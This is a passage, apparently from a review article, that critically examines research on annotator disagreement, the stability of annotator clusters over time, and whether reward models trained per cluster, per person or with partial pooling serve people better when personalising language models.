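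The rewording test is also hard to interpret on its own. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Across these pairs, 16.7 per cent of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. For one pair, which asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app, 22 per cent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, including one who gave 93 and 12.

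The researchers attribute these gaps to the wording. But the average scores for the two security prompts were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, so neither wording made annotators more worried on average. The wording may have affected people in opposite directions, or their answers may have been inconsistent. Repeating one of the prompts unchanged would help show which.

For another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. This looks more like an effect of wording, though some annotators may have thought the two requests really differed. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

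### Does filtering remove noise or difficult cases?

The finding that filtering changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They didn't use repeated questions. Instead, they used language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

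inconsistency ratio = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of the same number of their ratings drawn at random)

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all the prompts they rated. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a much lower ratio as a sign of stable ones.

However, prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a routine question to a request for help with stalking. One annotator rates them 90, 95, 90, 100 and 95. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. If randomly chosen ratings by either annotator have an average variance of 1,000, the first annotator's ratio is about 0.01 and the second's is about 1.1. By this measure, the second annotator looks like someone guessing, although they may have distinguished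 carefully between the prompts and might give the same ratings next week.

The second annotator also has a lower average rating, 54 against 94, so filtering by this ratio would keep the stricter annotator and remove the more permissive one. The researchers found the same pattern in the real data, where annotators' inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But some of the correlation may come from the measure, which gives people a higher inconsistency score if they see large differences between prompts on the same theme.

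The filter also splits annotators at the median and removes half of them. To measure its effect, the researchers simulated many panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't explain in their appendix how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. Removing a random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison, because that would probably change some close verdicts too.

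Inconsistency also depended more on the theme than on the person. After the researchers' statistical model accounted for annotators' measured traits, differences between themes explained about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators explained about 11 per cent. If a project gives people different batches of prompts, a filter like this could remove annotators just because they got the difficult ones. This is probably a smaller problem in PluriHarms. At least 90 of its 100 annotators rated both prompts in each pair used for the rewording test, so most people seem to have seen much the same material.

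The filter may well remove some careless ratings, but the results can't show how many of the discarded ratings were careless and how many were careful judgments of difficult prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend a better check: repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that this would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between prompts should give similar ratings the second time, unlike one who guesses.

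### Inferring reasons from edits

A language model can also guess at the reasons for an edit from the text before and after it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* sets out a general framework for this, called PRELUDE, and an algorithm called CIPHER, which dates from 2024. CIPHER repeats these steps for each new piece of writing:

1. The user provides a document to summarise or notes for an email.
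2. CIPHER finds the one or five most similar past documents and retrieves the description of the user's preference that it stored with each.
3. If there are several descriptions, a language model combines them into one, such as "brief, with bullet points". The assistant then writes a draft to match.
4. The user edits the draft. The Levenshtein distance, here counted in word-pieces instead of characters, measures how much they changed.
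5. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the language model which preference best explains the edits, and stores the answer.

The researchers tested CIPHER on a user simulated by GPT-4. They had chosen the user's preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

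Two other methods inferred a single preference for all types of document. On summaries, they led to 20 and 35 per cent more editing than learning nothing. An edit histogram also mixes document types, so someone who expands summaries and shortens emails could look like someone who does a bit of both in every document.

An assistant can save its user a great deal of editing while often misidentifying what they want. For CIPHER, the researchers checked whether each inferred description was closer to the user's real preference for that type of document than to their preferences for the other types. For emails, a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The version of CIPHER that led to the least editing was right 36 per cent of the time. The most accurate version was right 49 per cent of the time, but the user had to do about 50 per cent more editing. The results varied a lot between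 the three runs, so this ranking may not hold up.

PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits. This was largely true of the simulated user, which the researchers had told to edit according to a preference, but it isn't true of Tess. CIPHER infers a preference from her deletions without checking whether a preference caused them, so its result would probably be that she likes short answers.

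The researchers also tested CIPHER with three people, who left 60 per cent of its drafts unchanged, compared with 77 per cent when the assistant had been given the correct preference. But the researchers told these people which preference to apply, so the test couldn't show whether CIPHER can discover a preference that someone already has. Evidence on that question is still scarce. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, published in January 2026, tests newer algorithms for learning from edits but leaves a study with people to future work.

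With real users, the model's first guess can also affect the edits it later learns from. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an article about hot dogs summarised for young children. The model wrongly guesses that the user likes a question-and-answer format. The user makes the language suitable for children but leaves the format alone, so the edited text seems to confirm a preference they never had. Baumler and colleagues' participants also left much of the model's style in place.

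A developer could avoid this by asking people to write some texts from scratch. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) points out that doing so would probably make the assistant less pleasant to use.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

The most direct way to tell Ruth, Sam and Tess apart is to ask them why they deleted each sentence. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied whether such explanations differ consistently from person to person. They used two datasets, each with only four annotators, who explained every judgment in writing. In one, the annotators judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they rated how closely two texts paraphrased each other. Neither dataset involved an assistant's answers.

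An annotator's explanation can reveal much more than their label. Given "He's a bad lot" and "He's a dishonest person", one annotator chose "neither" and explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. Another annotator could choose the same label because they didn't know what "a bad lot" meant.

Explanations of the same item also tend to resemble one another, because they discuss the same sentences. To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues turned each item, and each annotator's label and explanation, into a vector and calculated

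v = e − (e · x)x

Here x is the vector for the item and e is the vector for the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. The dot product e · x measures how far e points in the direction of x, and subtracting (e · x)x removes that part. The remainder, v, should depend more on the annotator and less on the item than e does.

The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the annotator from v. On the first dataset, it was right about 57 per cent of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that these annotators had lasting habits, and that one explanation is usually too little to reveal them.

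It is less clear what the habits were. The vectors include the label, and one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others. The annotators also differed in how much they wrote and how often they used words such as "might". The classifier still identified people almost perfectly after the researchers removed the parts of the vectors that such features could predict, so the differences went beyond those features. Chen and colleagues still describe the remaining signal as a mixture of reasoning and writing habits, and two annotators could write very differently while wanting the same thing.

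A short summary of someone's habits can also leave out most of what distinguishes them. The researchers gave a small language model a written profile of each annotator, based on 50 of their judgments and explanations, and had it imitate them. On the first dataset, a classifier judging these imitations gave the intended annotator an average probability of 0.23, no better than chance. Giving the model the 50 examples as well raised this to 0.49. Profiles worked better on the paraphrase data, at 0.65, but adding the examples still helped a lot. CIPHER also reduces a person's edits to a short description, so it could lose information in the same way.

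People can also give sincere reasons that don't explain what they did. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has switched the option you chose. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online annotators compared pairs of AI-written texts. In four of each annotator's comparisons, the researchers presented the rejected text as the annotator's choice and collected a justification for it. Thirty-nine annotators didn't report any of the swaps.

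Some justifications cited features of the swapped text, so these annotators were explaining a choice they had never made. Others matched the original choice, and some were too vague to classify. Some annotators may have noticed a swap and not mentioned it. A fluent and specific explanation doesn't prove that the annotator had that reason when they chose, though the experiment doesn't show that stated reasons are worthless.

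Annotators may also have an incentive to hide their reasons. A paid worker gains little by admitting they were in a hurry, so Tess might well say, as Ruth would, that the answer was too wordy.

A developer could check these explanations by changing the task. If all three annotators have a tight deadline and get a long answer with no false claims, Ruth and Tess should still delete half of it, while Sam should leave it alone. If they then get a similar answer with plenty of time, only Ruth should still delete half. The annotators don't have to explain themselves, but the developer can only test for reasons they have thought of in advance. For example, a fourth annotator who deletes moralising would look just like Ruth if the long answers happened to contain it.

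## Do annotators stay in the same cluster over time?

If Tess gets longer deadlines next month, she will probably delete less. A developer who had put her in a cluster of heavy deleters would then have to move her or keep using her edits to train a model that no longer suits her. The studies below use repeated moral choices, Wikipedia edit records, Reddit posts and labels on existing texts. None of them tracks over time how people edit or compare an assistant's answers.

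### Stable clusters with changing members

Stability can mean that people give the same answers when asked the same questions again, that they stay in the same clusters, or that the crowd keeps dividing into the same clusters even if people move between them.

Suppose 100 annotators form two clusters of 50, one that mostly deletes and one that mostly rewords. Every month, 20 randomly chosen members of each cluster move to the other. Both clusters always have 50 members with the same habits, so an analyst who looks only at the clusters will see no change. But each annotator has just a 60 per cent chance of staying put in any month. After two months, those in their original cluster are the ones who stayed twice or moved twice:

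0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

This is hardly better than a coin toss, and the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings would be about 0.

The monthly totals don't show how long people stay. If the same 40 people swapped clusters every month and the other 60 never moved, the totals would be identical, but after two months everyone would be back where they started. A developer has to follow individuals over at least three periods to tell these cases apart.

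Some apparent moves between clusters are mistakes in placing people. In the earlier example with two known types of annotator, using ten edits per person put about 8 per cent of people in the wrong cluster. If an analyst places the same people again using ten new edits per person, about one in seven will seem to have moved, even if nobody's habits have changed.

To estimate real movement, the analyst can place everyone twice using different edits from the same month, then again using the same number of edits from the next month. Let w be the share of people whose cluster differs within the month, and b the share whose cluster differs between months. With two clusters, and mistakes that are independent and equally likely in both directions, the share who really moved is

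m = (b − w) / (1 − 2w)

If w is 0.14 and b is 0.20, m is about 0.08, so most of the apparent moves are mistakes.

Comparing memberships can also miss a change that everyone shares. In the crowd of 200 deleters, the light and heavy groups averaged 22 and 38 per cent deletions. If everyone's share rose by 16 points, k-means would produce the same two groups, although the light deleters would now delete as much as the heavy ones used to. The analyst can detect this by also assigning people to the nearest of the old centres.

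### Repeated choices about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as their years on the waiting list, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about 45 hours apart on average. The researchers recruited 1,410 people and report on the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Those who dropped out or failed the attention checks may have been less consistent.

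Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, so a person who completed three sessions saw each of these six times. The researchers shuffled the features and varied which patient was on the left, which made the repeats harder to recognise. They then calculated each person's response stability for each case:

response stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times they saw the case)

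On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

These rates are closer to what guessing would produce than they look. The "more common answer" is whichever one a person gave more often, so someone who chose six answers by coin toss would give the other answer only about 34 per cent of the time on average.

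People were less consistent on cases that their other choices suggested were difficult for them, and those who took more features into account were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this, because noise would produce the same link. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose preferences never change will still switch answers more often when the two options have similar scores.

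A person can contradict themselves on a few hard cases and still weigh the features in much the same way overall. To measure how consistently people weighed the features, the researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person's choices in each session. They then used each person's models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how often the predictions agreed, with a correction for chance similar to kappa's. They call this model stability. It is more relevant to developers using clusters than response stability is, because clusters usually depend on patterns across many answers.

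Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. Sixty choices aren't many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person would differ even if that person hadn't changed. This estimation error should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, so the decline suggests that some people did change. The evidence is weak, partly because people who took longer breaks may have differed in other ways.

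The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers | Model | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much weight they gave them |

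About a quarter of the participants had one kind of stability without the other, although some of them may have been close to a median. A median split labels about half of any set of participants unstable, however consistent they are, so these groups are not natural types.

With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate in predicting held-out choices was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With one model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group.

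A good test of whether a model is out of date is whether its error grows over time. Higher error alone doesn't show that it is, because if someone departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. For the people who were unstable on both measures, error grew significantly after three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained models, but the growth was modest. For models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies a rise of roughly four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later choice.

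This is a reason for developers not to recluster every few days. Each person's weights changed little between sessions compared with the error in estimating them, so pooling several sessions would probably place people more accurately. The study lasted only about a week for most people, so it can't show how long a cluster remains accurate after that.

### Has someone changed their mind?

Suppose two people see the same case twice in each of three sessions:

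| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A, A | B, B | B, B | 0.67 |
| Omar | A, B | B, A | B, B | 0.67 |

Nora never contradicts herself within a session and seems to have changed her mind after the first one. Omar contradicts himself in two sessions out of three, which looks more like noise. Keswani and colleagues repeated cases both within and between sessions, so their design would allow this comparison, but response stability pools all the answers and gives Nora and Omar the same score.

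Even a lasting change like Nora's may not come from careful thought. The people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, and Keswani and colleagues suggest this may be because they were getting tired and saving effort. If so, a developer should probably trust their earlier choices. The other explanation they offer is that participants worked out what mattered to them by making choices, which would make the later ones better. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

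Asking annotators for their reasons might not settle the question either. The researchers asked those who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most consistent answers tended to name more features than their choices seemed to depend on, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant. They may have stopped paying attention to things they still cared about, or not known how they were choosing.

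A developer who reclusters on the latest feedback assumes that people's most recent behaviour is the best guide to what they want. This is right for someone who has reconsidered, but reclustering would also move Tess towards the heavy deleters whenever her deadlines got tighter. Some training methods rely on the same assumption by giving recent choices more weight.

### Roles on Wikipedia

Wikipedia seems to resemble the example of the two clusters whose members change. *Turbulent stability of emergent roles* (Arazy, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2016) sampled 1,000 articles and tracked 700,000 activities by 200,000 participants, recording the type of each activity. It defined roles as typical patterns of activity. Individuals moved between roles, and many people joined or left, but the set of roles remained highly stable.

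The researchers attribute this stability to the articles. An article needs different kinds of work at different stages, and people adjust what they do to match. For example, a new article may need more facts, while a mature one mostly needs tidying up. An assistant's annotators could change clusters in the same way when a developer gives them drafts from a new model. If the new model makes fewer factual errors, people who used to correct facts may spend their time on wording instead.

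Some of the turbulence may be noise. The 200,000 people performed 700,000 activities, an average of only 3.5 each, and someone with so few could easily seem to change roles by chance. The stability of the roles is less affected, since it depends on the whole crowd's activity.

Krishna, Billot and Jullien (2018), in *A clustering approach to infer Wikipedia contributors' profile*, reach what sounds like a very different conclusion, that contributors' profiles can be identified early in their involvement. They studied 171 contributors to the Romanian Wikipedia and 274 to the Danish one, all with more than 100 edits. Their six measures covered the amount and timing of edits, such as the average number per month and the longest gap between two edits, but not what the edits did.

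They found four clusters in the Romanian data and used the Danish data to check them:

| Profile | Romanian | Danish |
|---|---|---|
| "On a mission": short bursts of work between long absences | 15% | 16% |
| Casual: neither intense nor focused | 54% | 53% |
| Regular: active in many consecutive months | 28% | 22% |
| Top: extremely active | 4% | 9% |

Finding similar profiles in two languages is some evidence that the set of clusters is stable, but it doesn't show that individuals stay in them. The researchers also didn't test the claim that the profiles are identifiable early. They calculated all six measures from each contributor's whole history, and one of these, the longest absence, can't be known from a newcomer's first month. To test the claim, they would need to assign people to profiles using only their first few weeks of edits, then compare the results with the profiles from their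 full histories. The claim is plausible, at least for the biggest contributors, who were already very active at the start in earlier research the researchers cite.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A person could remain a regular contributor for ten years, editing every month, while moving from adding facts to fixing grammar. Krishna and colleagues also studied only people with more than 100 edits, who may have more settled habits than the much larger group that Arazy and colleagues tracked. Krishna and colleagues mention a later study by Arazy's group in which some people changed roles over time and others kept to one.

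If annotators are like Wikipedia's editors, a developer could keep the same clusters for a long time but would have to reassign people to them more often. Old data may also be more reliable for how much someone edits than for what kinds of edits they make. However, nobody in either study was editing a model's answers, and Wikipedia's volunteers choose their own articles, while paid annotators usually work on what they are assigned.

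### Does most variation lie within people?

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 73 per cent of the variation in the psychology people express on Reddit is within individuals. They collected three posts from different forums by each of 1,667 users, and extracted features from each post in two ways, one based on word lists and one on GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used each set of features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author, giving scores on 26 scales for traits such as extraversion and attitudes to risk.

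The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = (variance between people) / (variance between people + variance within people + measurement error)

It is 1 if each person always gets the same score and people differ from one another, and 0 if there are no lasting differences between people. It averaged 0.27 over the 26 scales.

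The other 73 per cent includes measurement error as well as real changes in people. Even if nobody ever changed, the ICC would be 0.27 if the variance between people was 27 and the measurement error had a variance of 73.

The error seems large. When the two methods measured the same trait in the same posts, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues point out that the two methods' scores for a post across all 26 scales had an average correlation of 0.71. But this could happen just because nearly everyone scores higher on some scales than on others. For example, most posts may score low on gambling and high on concern for others.

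There is also a problem in the other direction. With only three posts per person, people's averages will differ by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that this inflates their estimate of the differences between people. They don't say by how much. If they left this error in completely, pure noise would produce an ICC of 0.25, because the average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score:

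(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

In that case, an ICC of 0.27 would shrink to about 0.04 after correction. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would not give such similar results on all 26 scales, but with this many users, pure noise would give a value close to 0.25 on every scale.

The researchers also sorted the posts into six clusters with k-means, and only 5.3 per cent of users had all three posts in the same cluster. If posts were assigned at random to clusters of equal size, 2.8 per cent of users would have all three in the same one. If the clusters instead contained 30, 25, 15, 12, 10 and 8 per cent of the posts, the figure would be 4.9 per cent. Users therefore stayed in one cluster hardly more often than by chance. This could mean that people vary a lot from post to post, or that one post is too little to assign a person to a cluster.

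Some of the variation within people is probably real. The researchers predicted five differences between the forums, such as higher neuroticism scores in posts on a depression forum, and confirmed all five with both methods. Someone can write anxiously about their health and confidently about their savings on the same day. An annotator might also edit medical answers and jokes differently, so if a developer reclustered after every batch, the clusters could change just because the topics did. It would be better to wait to recluster until each person has given feedback on a range of topics.

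### One annotator, months apart

Longer gaps are rare in this research. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on one expert who annotated English translations of three Sumerian myths. The expert worked through each myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Each time, they divided the text into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation".

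The expert divided the myths in much the same places each time but labelled the parts differently. Agreement between passes (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries, depending on the myth, and 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the changes.

In one myth, many of the expert's changes moved the start of a label one stretch of text earlier or later. This happened 30 times across the comparisons between passes, against 12 expected by chance. A histogram doesn't record where a label falls, so the expert's label counts might be more stable than the labels themselves. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, which makes the result less convincing.

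Editors may behave differently, since the professional editors who revised academic papers agreed more often on labels than on which passages to edit. The two results don't conflict, because the editing study compared different people at one time, while Shvets compared one person at different times. Together they suggest that a developer should measure the stability of locations and categories separately.

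Shvets also had three families of language models annotate the myths ten times each. The models' labels were more consistent than the expert's, and Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels could be a sign that a model wrote supposedly human annotations. One expert is too little evidence for such a test. The model runs were also almost simultaneous, while the expert's were months apart.

One expert's relabelling of Sumerian myths is too little evidence for deciding how often to recluster annotators. The expert might have changed just as many labels after a week, so Shvets proposes a retest after a short interval. If labels vary as much after a week as after ten months, placing each annotator in a cluster requires more items, and reclustering more often won't help. If labels vary much more after ten months, the old placements are probably out of date.

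### Habits that change during a project

Annotators may also change as they work through a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native Setswana speakers labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in one training batch and seven main batches. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last.

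Two of the three also began to give the same label many times in a row, which the researchers interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. Across the annotators, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. But randomly ordered labels, in the proportions of the final dataset, would produce runs averaging about 1.6, so a batch with a slightly more uneven mix of tweets could account for some of the increase.

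The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state and so set similar boundaries between labels. This effect is hard to separate from changes over the course of the project, because the time between annotators was also longer in later batches. Those batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of the semester, so the students may have had less attention for the task.

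The batches contained different tweets, so the study doesn't show that any annotator would have labelled an old tweet differently. Tweet length and language mix had almost no relationship with agreement, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the later tweets were just harder.

A developer should still be careful about forming clusters from annotators' first batch and using them for the rest of a project. It would be safer to check the clusters after each batch, comparing annotators only on batches they have all completed. Otherwise, a new annotator could be put in a different cluster from someone with the same tastes who has been working for two months. Repeating a few old items in every batch would help show whether the annotators or the material had changed.

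### Choosing when to recluster

Reclustering more often leaves less data for each placement. Suppose annotators of the two known types make ten independent edits a week. If the developer assigns them to clusters every week using only the latest edits, about one in seven will seem to switch clusters each time without having changed. Assigning them every two weeks, with 20 edits each, reduces this to about one in 25. The developer would probably need more edits from real annotators, because their edits come in bunches and their types are less distinct.

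A fixed schedule can also miss the times when behaviour is most likely to change. A new model, editing tool, pay scheme or set of instructions could shift everyone's histogram within a day. The developer can keep a small set of drafts for annotators to edit before and after such a change. If annotators edit these drafts the same way after a new model arrives, any change in the histograms from their other work probably comes from the new model's answers.

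Instead of discarding old feedback, the developer can let it count for less as time passes. Suppose the evidence up to last month made it 95 per cent likely that an annotator belonged with the deleters, and about 8 per cent of people move between the two clusters each month. Before the developer looks at any new edits, the probability that the annotator is still a deleter is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 ≈ 0.88

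The new edits can then raise or lower this figure. In the example where 40 per cent of people move every month, the same calculation gives 0.59, so the developer has to place people almost entirely from their new edits.

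## Does training a model for each cluster serve people better?

A model for each cluster can serve people better than one model for everyone if people in different clusters want different things and each cluster has enough data. There is much less evidence that cluster models do better than a shared model with a small adjustment for each person. None of the studies below gave people an assistant trained for their own cluster and asked them whether it was better. Most measured how well a model predicted people's choices, or had another language model judge the answers.

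### Four designs and the data they need

A developer can train one model for everyone, one per cluster, or one per person. A fourth design, partial pooling, estimates each person's preferences from their own feedback but moves the estimate towards the group's average.

A model for a smaller group can fit its members better, but it has less data to learn from. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, records 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people held with 21 language models in late 2023, along with their scores for 68,371 replies. One model for everyone can learn from all of these scores. A model for one of ten equal clusters would have about 6,800, and a model for one person would have about 49 on average.

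Many studies of personalisation use PRISM because it links every score to a pseudonymous ID and a profile with the person's demographics, a short description of their values and their views on how a model should behave. Participants chose their own prompts and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They all spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't affect the scores. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about preferences for long or short answers, which were the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

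Partial pooling decides how far to trust a person's own feedback with the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance between people, which Saravanan and colleagues write as τ. σ² is the variance of one person's feedback around their own average, and n is how many pieces of feedback they have given. The estimate is w times the person's own average plus (1 − w) times the group's average.

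Suppose annotators rate answers with bullet points from 1 to 5, with τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.24. For someone with six ratings,

w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.24/6) = 0.5

If an annotator's ratings average 3.9 and the group's average is 3.5, the estimate is 3.7. With 24 ratings, w, the weight on the annotator's own average, rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 3.82.

The average squared error of each design depends on the number of ratings and on whether the crowd has real groups:

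| Design | 6 ratings each | 24 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate for everyone | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| One estimate per person | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Partial pooling | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Two clusters, in a crowd that varies along a bell curve | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Two clusters, in a crowd with two distinct types | 0.021 | 0.004 |

For the two cluster rows, the developer puts each person in a high or a low cluster based on their ratings, then uses the true average of that cluster's members. With six ratings each, partial pooling does at least as well as clusters in both crowds. With 24 ratings each, clusters do better only if the two types are real. A developer who has found real groups can combine the designs by pulling each person's estimate towards their cluster's average instead of the whole crowd's.

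A reward model has to learn far more than one number per person, so separate models need much more feedback than this example suggests. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each person's preferences as a mix of shared reward functions. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, this method predicted the user's choices better than a pooled model did. Separate models for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match it.

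In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and Mao (2025) prove a bound on the error of a reward model that adapts to individuals. The bound depends on both the number of comparisons and the number of people who provide them. A model given ten thousand more comparisons from the same ten annotators would learn a lot about those ten, but little about how other people differ. Barreto and colleagues also conclude that adapting should help most where users disagree considerably.

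### Comparing cluster and individual models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, made an early comparison of the designs. Their method, P-RLHF, trains a single language model and gives it a list of numbers describing the user before each prompt. They define three versions:

- In the population version, everyone has the same numbers.
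- In the individual version, each person has the shared numbers plus a personal offset.
- In the cluster version, each person's numbers are a weighted mix of K shared lists, so someone can belong partly to several clusters.

They first tested the individual version on ten workers from the collection of Reddit summaries. They replaced the workers' real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three.

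Li and colleagues count this as the ideal result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who always picks the shorter text has an unlimited preference for it, so an empty text gets the highest score. But a person who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, so a personalised model can fit their choices perfectly and be useless to them.

The researchers then trained on PRISM and compared the cluster and individual versions. GPT-4o played each user, with their profile and feedback as a guide, and chose between two replies. One came from P-RLHF. The other came either from a model with ordinary preference training, which also saw the user's profile, or from PRISM itself, where it was the reply the participant had preferred. The table shows how many of 76 comparisons P-RLHF won, counting ties as wins:

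| Version | Against ordinary training | Against the participant's preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 49 (64%) | 46 (61%) |
| 10 clusters | 47 (62%) | 47 (62%) |
| 100 clusters | 50 (66%) | 46 (61%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the cluster version works best on PRISM, but it leads by one comparison out of 76. The margin of error on each percentage is about 11 points, even if all the comparisons are independent. Half of the 20 test users were also new to the model, so it gave them generic numbers instead of an individual offset or a mix of clusters. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether individual offsets or clusters work better.

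GPT-4o may also be a poor stand-in for the users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4, on personalised answers, and the stronger judges' scores correlated with people's ratings at only around 0.3. Trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so no judge could match them all. Still, a lead of one comparison means very little with a judge this inaccurate.

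Other comparisons are inconclusive. Sorensen and colleagues' value-profile clusters predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles on two datasets and much worse on two others. The two cluster models that Shashidhar and colleagues trained were barely better than guessing.

Training a bigger shared model doesn't seem to be enough. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on preferences specific to each user, a 20-billion-parameter model scored lower than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three topic areas.

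### Correcting for how people use a scale

One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses partial pooling to correct for this. A shared reward model scores each reply, and a straight line for each person turns the score into a predicted rating:

predicted rating = α × (model's score) + β

People who rate generously have a higher β, and people whose ratings vary more have a higher α. PEBS estimates both from a person's past ratings, then moves them towards the population average using the weight w.

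For 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points out of 100 with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with partial pooling. Most of the improvement came from giving each person their own line. Pooling only the intercept β, with no personal slopes, also achieved most of the improvement, so PEBS mainly estimates how generously or harshly each person rates.

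Raj estimates that β has a variance of about 116 between people, and that the noise in a single rating has a variance of about 552. By the formula for w, five ratings are enough to give a person's own β about half the weight:

116 / (116 + 552/5) ≈ 0.51

PEBS also did better than a single line from five ratings per person, but worse with around three. Separate lines without pooling matched the single line only at 20 ratings per person.

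However, PEBS doesn't change which reply the model predicts a person will prefer. As long as α is positive, the reply with the higher score also gets the higher predicted rating, whether the person is harsh or generous. The model picked the preferred reply 68.3 per cent of the time with and without the correction. If some people prefer long answers and others prefer short ones, an assistant that always gave the highest-scoring answer would still give everyone the same one. Raj argues that the correction still matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

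Grouping did better in one of Raj's comparisons. When the test held out whole conversations, P-GenRM, which learns typical users and groups people around them, reduced the error by 8.1 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for PEBS. This is some evidence for clusters, though P-GenRM also does extra computation for each prediction, which may explain part of its lead.

Better predictions may not lead to better answers either. Raj cites a 2025 study in which the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting assistant was only 0.08 to 0.31.

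### Personalising one feature at a time

A developer can also keep most of the reward model the same for everyone and personalise only a few features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find candidate features in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each reply in a pair into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few features at a time, learns 32 features of these differences. About four are active for any pair.
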